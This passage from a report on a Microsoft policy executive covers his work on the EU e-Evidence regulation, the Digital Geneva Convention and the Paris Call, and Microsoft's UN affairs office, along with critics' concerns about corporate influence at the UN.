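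Frank's other main privacy subject was police access to emails and files held by companies in other countries. He had already dealt with it in Redmond, where he worked on the Irish email case. In Microsoft's *Finding Solutions for Law Enforcement Access to Digital Evidence* (2017), he wrote that countries often apply their laws to conduct abroad, as when a competition authority punishes a foreign cartel that raises prices at home. But he argued that a search warrant is an exercise of police power, and that using it in another country without permission violates that country's sovereignty. He again called for international agreements, including one between the EU and the United States.

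The EU began with requests between its own members. In April 2018 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities in one EU country directly order a provider in another to hand over data. Frank, Lange and Cossette (2018), in *The eEvidence Proposal*, called it "an encouraging start". They liked that it covered only stored data and not wiretaps, left out government hacking and had a procedure for orders that conflicted with another country's law. They also welcomed the Commission's recognition that police should sometimes go to the business that controls the data instead of its cloud provider. Microsoft had asked for this in a meeting with the Commission, probably in 2017.

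Frank was much less happy with the version that the member states' governments agreed in December 2018. In November 2019, Frank and Cossette (2019), in *E-Evidence*, asked for four more safeguards:

1. Providers should be free to tell users about an order unless a judge has forbidden it.
2. The country where the targeted person lives should have a chance to invoke its own legal protections. This would not be a great burden, they argued, because only about 7% of the police demands Microsoft received concerned someone in another EU country.
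3. Providers should have the right to contest an order that they consider unlawful or too broad.
4. Police should have to use the European procedure in cross-border cases, so that they cannot avoid its protections by using national orders.

The request about notice went further than Frank's 2014 rules for Microsoft's own searches, which had promised customers no notice.

The European Parliament was more sympathetic than the governments. In January 2020, trade associations, including one Microsoft belonged to, said they were "encouraged" by proposed changes to the bill (Newman, 2020, *Tech Companies 'Encouraged' by Fundamental Rights Changes in Draft EU e-Evidence Bill*). The EU agreed the final regulation in 2023, to apply from 18 August 2026.

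Frank got part of what he wanted. The authority that issues an order must normally inform the person concerned, but it can delay this without the separate judicial order he had proposed. For more sensitive kinds of data, the authority must often notify a second country, which can refuse the order on certain grounds. That country is where the provider has its European base or representative, not where the targeted person lives. Providers can raise particular objections, such as press freedom or a conflict with the law of a country outside the EU, but Frank had requested a broader right to contest orders.

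The agreement with the United States took longer. Negotiations began in September 2019, while Frank was still in Brussels. They were unfinished in April 2025, when Smith urged both sides to conclude them that year (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *Microsoft urges EU, US to wrap up e-evidence talks*).

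## What did he do on cyber norms and at the United Nations?

Frank spent much of his last five years at Microsoft arguing for agreed limits on state cyberattacks and, from March 2020, building up the company's UN affairs office. He promoted the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on conduct in cyberspace. By 2020 he did not see a binding treaty as urgent, although Microsoft had called for one in 2017. He said very little in public about AI at the UN.

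### The Digital Geneva Convention

Cyber norms are agreed but mostly non-binding standards for how states and others should behave in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts recommended a set in 2015. On 14 February 2017 Smith argued that governments should go further and adopt "new and binding rules". In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), he compared his proposal to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in war. He wanted similar protection for civilians in peacetime because state hackers had shifted from military and economic spying to attacks on companies and elections. His main example was North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony over a film.

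The convention would have had four main parts:

- Governments would not attack private companies or critical infrastructure, or hack to steal intellectual property.
- They would help companies detect attacks and recover from them.
- They would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.
- An independent organisation, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Smith's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

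In return, technology companies would act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and helping no one attack. The third part would have benefited Microsoft directly, since spies look for flaws in its products, but it would also have made its users safer. It was probably the hardest part for governments to accept, because they would have had to give up tools their own agencies used.

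Frank wrote about the subject ten days later in Microsoft's *Why we need new rules to deal with cyber insecurity* (2017). He had just been to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials, where Microsoft hosted a discussion of cyber norms and he introduced Madeleine Albright, the former US Secretary of State. He wrote that 40 countries were known to be developing offensive cyber capabilities. He thought a global agreement should help countries work together on attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) and should hold the attackers accountable.

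Frank mentioned Smith's proposal but was more cautious, and did not ask for the rules to be binding. He thought agreement was most likely on elections, where he had found an "overwhelming consensus" in Munich that states should not interfere with each other's balloting, counting or reporting of results. He warned that agreement might be harder on other issues. Even on elections, the consensus covered only the running of the vote, though Frank also mentioned fake news and the publication of stolen private material, which can influence voters without interfering with the voting itself.

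### The Paris Call

UN negotiations on cyber rules broke down in 2017. On 12 November 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace to revive the effort. The Hans India (2018) reported that technology companies had pushed for it first and that French officials then redrafted it to include work by UN experts.

Frank's own part in the launch is unclear. He later wrote that he took part in "multi-stakeholder projects such as the Paris Call" while in Brussels, but there is no evidence that he drafted or negotiated the text. There is clearer evidence that he promoted the Call afterwards.

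The Call's supporters pledge to work together on nine principles:

1. Protect people and critical infrastructure from harmful cyber activity.
2. Protect the internet's availability and integrity.
3. Prevent foreign interference in elections.
4. Prevent the theft of intellectual property.
5. Stop the spread of malicious software.
6. Keep digital products secure throughout their lifetime.
7. Improve "cyber hygiene", or basic security practices.
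8. Stop companies and other private groups from hacking back at attackers.
9. Promote international norms of responsible behaviour.

In *Paris Call*, a Microsoft post marking the call's first anniversary in November 2019, Frank reported that signatories had nearly tripled to more than 1,000, including 74 states, more than 600 companies and more than 350 other organisations. He called this a "widespread, global, multi-stakeholder consensus". That was too generous, because 42 of the 74 states were European and more than 60% of the UN's members, including China, Russia, India and the United States, had not signed.

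He tried hardest to persuade the United States. More than 130 American organisations and public authorities had signed, including the states of Colorado, Virginia and Washington, and he argued that the federal government had already endorsed everything in the Call except the protection of elections. The federal government joined in 2021. By May 2022, 81 countries had joined, according to Schneier on Security's *Corporate Involvement in International Cybersecurity Treaties* (2022), so only seven had done so in the previous two and a half years.

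The Call is not binding, so a state can sign it, attack another country's power grid and face no penalty under it. The Call also did not create the investigating body that Smith had wanted.

Frank answered that signatories would not only abide by the principles but also carry out joint projects to put them into practice. Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy had started a project on election interference, to collect good practice and help countries defend themselves. Microsoft was also working with the Internet Society and other groups on cyber hygiene.

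The projects are a good answer to the charge that the Call was only words, because better defences are useful whether or not an attacker has signed anything. But the projects did little to restrain attackers, which was the purpose of the 2017 proposal.

### Why Microsoft opened a UN office

Microsoft announced the UN Affairs office on 17 January 2020. In an interview that year with USCIB, the US Council for International Business, Frank said the company had been dealing with the UN more and more through projects such as the Paris Call and the Christchurch Call, a 2019 pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content from the internet. He said many companies come to New York in September for the General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of government attend, but Microsoft decided to stay all year because the officials and negotiations are still there afterwards.

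Frank believed that no other company had an office like Microsoft's for UN affairs. He wrote in September 2020, in Microsoft's *Our interconnected world requires collective action*, that the idea had met with "a few puzzled expressions".

Microsoft (2020) said the office would build relationships with UN representatives, look for new partnerships and argue for the UN's priorities inside Microsoft. It would also support teams that dealt with the UN on "policy and business issues", so its work was partly commercial.

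By September 2020 Frank had seven colleagues:

- In New York were Jamal Edwards, Michael Karimian and Frank's chief of staff, Lani Cossette.
- Jean-Yves Art and Daniel Akinmade Emejulu were in Geneva, where they already dealt with UN offices and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.
- Steve Crown and Bernard Shen, both human rights lawyers, were in Seattle.

Several of them were continuing work they had done before, so the new office was partly a reorganisation.

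The team dealt with the heads of UN agencies, ambassadors and their delegations, and the office of the President of the General Assembly, which needed help holding meetings online during the pandemic. Frank found the UN familiar after Brussels because in both places he worked with an international institution and its member governments.

He announced seven priorities for the General Assembly session that began that month: human rights, the environment, democracy and "cyberpeace", jobs and growth, education, broadband, and better technology for the UN itself. Two had targets: Microsoft would help 25 million people learn digital skills and bring internet access to 40 million people in Africa, Latin America and Asia by 2022. This was a lot for eight people to cover, even though other Microsoft departments ran most of the projects.

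### Projects as well as policy

In a Q&A that Microsoft published after the UN's 2020 high-level week, Frank said companies should come to the UN "not just to talk about policy, but to work on projects together". He added that a company had the staff and operational support to get things done.

One such project was the Learning Passport, an online learning platform that Microsoft developed with the University of Cambridge and UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The partners originally designed it to teach refugee and displaced children. When schools closed in 2020, they quickly expanded it so that countries could put their own curricula online, and planned to add material for teachers.

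The project is a good example of what he meant, because UNICEF works with governments that run schools and Microsoft can build and operate a platform. But it began before his office existed, and the office's role was to help such partnerships achieve more. Frank also told USCIB that pupils without affordable broadband and laptops risked falling behind as schooling moved online. An online platform alone could do little for those children.

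He returned to this problem in April 2021, after speaking at the General Assembly's first high-level debate on connectivity. In Microsoft's *Human-centered connectivity at the United Nations* (2021), he argued that governments should measure success by how many people use the internet and benefit from it, rather than by network coverage maps. By his figures, 2.5 to 3.5 billion people had a connection within reach but could not afford to use it, while about a billion had none at all. He also cited experts who put the gap in use at six times the gap in coverage, though his own figures give a ratio nearer three. Either way, building more networks would not be enough. People would also need cheaper access and devices, training and useful services, all of which would bring Microsoft more customers.

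"Multilateralism matters to global business," Frank said in September 2021, as quoted in Microsoft's *Climate change, the digital divide and public health*. He said a more successful UN would be good for both Microsoft and the world.

### Did he still want a binding cyber treaty?

By 2020 Frank wanted other work done before any new treaty. Norine Kennedy of USCIB asked him how to build support for its view that a binding UN cybersecurity treaty "risks doing more harm than good". Russia, China and other countries were pressing for one.

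Frank neither endorsed that view nor defended a treaty. He said the clearest message from the UN's talks was that countries wanted to build their capacity, meaning the skills and institutions to protect themselves and take part in the discussion. He proposed first helping more countries to engage fully, then turning principles they had already agreed on into concrete norms and practices, and only then considering "new legal instruments".

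Frank's emphasis was clearly different from Smith's in 2017, when Smith wrote that the foundation for new rules was "now in place" and that the time had come to adopt a convention. Three years later, Frank described the foundation as something countries still had to build.

The two positions can be reconciled, since Smith had also wanted governments to carry out existing norms, and Frank did not rule out a treaty. There were also good reasons to wait, because a treaty shaped by Russia and China might have been very different from the one Microsoft had proposed, and a country with few cyber specialists would have had little say in it. But Frank did not say how to judge when the preparation was complete, so putting it first could postpone binding rules indefinitely.

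The setting may have influenced his answer, since he was giving a friendly interview to USCIB and sat on its board. Even so, he did not repeat its opposition to a treaty.

Kate O'Sullivan, who ran Microsoft's separate Digital Diplomacy team, also spoke for the company on cyber norms. Microsoft published a post by her when the UN's cyber talks reached agreement in March 2021.

### What did he say about AI at the UN?

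There is very little from Frank on AI. His best opportunity to discuss it came when Kennedy asked him about the Secretary-General's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, published in June 2020, which had AI as one of its eight areas for action. Frank welcomed the Roadmap's multi-stakeholder approach and the plan to appoint a UN technology envoy. He named broadband, human rights, an open internet and digital security as important, but did not mention AI.

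As head of the UN office, he wrote two posts for Microsoft's main policy blog, neither of them about AI. His interviews and panels with GZERO Media, which worked with Microsoft on General Assembly events, covered the pandemic, broadband and climate change. In one he argued that measures of economic growth should take account of the cost of pollution. He probably came closest to discussing AI in September 2021, when he said that everybody has an interest in making "their social values" a framework for how technology changes their society. In Brussels he had made much the same point about facial recognition.

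In 2019 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems met engineering and ethical standards. Microsoft (2019) replied that such schemes would be helpful but that "locking in such mechanisms may be premature". It preferred that countries and companies share good practice and work through the OECD.

Microsoft sent this reply in September 2019, the same month as Frank's article on facial recognition. His article covered only one AI technology, so the two positions are compatible, but Microsoft was asking the UN to wait on AI as a whole while Frank was warning Europe of the danger of waiting on facial recognition. There is no sign that he wrote the reply or tried to change the company's position once he reached New York.

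### Should companies have this much influence at the UN?

Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, and his co-author Tarah Wheeler thought companies had far too much influence over the Paris Call. Microsoft and the Finnish security company F-Secure had chaired its working group on international norms, together with a research centre at the University of Florence. Schneier and Wheeler compared this to putting the arms manufacturers Boeing or Northrop Grumman in charge of US-Soviet nuclear arms talks. They objected to companies leading negotiations on rules that would apply to them, but they also did not want governments to work alone, which they thought had made the UN's telecommunications agency slow and ineffective.

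Other critics were more concerned about money. Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, warned in a 2015 study of a growing reliance on "corporate-led solutions to global problems". Informed Comment (2015) reported the study's findings that a growing share of the UN's money was earmarked for particular purposes and that exclusive partnerships were taking over some decisions. The worry applies even to useful projects like the Learning Passport, because a company naturally offers help that suits its own technology, and an agency short of funds may accept it even when something else is more urgent.

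The Roadmap that Frank had welcomed also led to a protest because it proposed a new high-level multi-stakeholder body for digital policy. In March 2021 Parminder (2021), in *Big Tech governing Big Tech*, circulated an open letter asking the Secretary-General to drop the idea, arguing that private donors would fund the body and large technology companies would dominate it. More than 170 groups joined the protest, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*. On funding, Microsoft was closer to these critics than they might have expected. In 2019 it had urged the UN to pay for the Internet Governance Forum from its regular budget because voluntary donations were too small and unreliable.

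Frank had addressed concerns of this kind in 2020, before the open letter and Schneier and Wheeler's essay appeared, when he answered a friendly question about whether Microsoft was a partner of the UN. "We're not a government; we don't pretend to be," he said. He added that Microsoft was not invited to some meetings but could help with some things.

The reply doesn't address these critics' objection that a company could shape decisions without having a vote, by paying for projects or by chairing the group that discusses the rules. None of them thought Microsoft was posing as a government. Frank also wanted to do more than help with projects. In September 2020 he wrote that states, companies and civil society should build consensus on how to reform the world's institutions.

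He argued more convincingly that governments cannot solve problems such as insecure networks by themselves. Companies own and run much of the internet and are often the first to see an attack, so negotiators need their knowledge. That justifies consulting companies, but not letting them chair the talks.

### The office since 2022

After Frank left for Illumina, Microsoft gave the job to Chris Sharrock, a former British ambassador to the OECD. *Who's who in #globaldev* (Ainsworth, 2022) listed the appointment among those made in June 2022. Sharrock's title covers other international organisations as well as the UN. In May 2025 he led a team in New York, Geneva and Paris and, like Frank, sat on USCIB's board, according to *Mr. Chris Sharrock* (2025), a biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

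The UN's cyber talks now have their own forum, the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, described in November 2026 as permanent and state-led. At its first full session, in July 2026, states were still discussing how to carry out voluntary norms, and they also held a dialogue with companies and other outside groups. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which existed when Frank ran the office.
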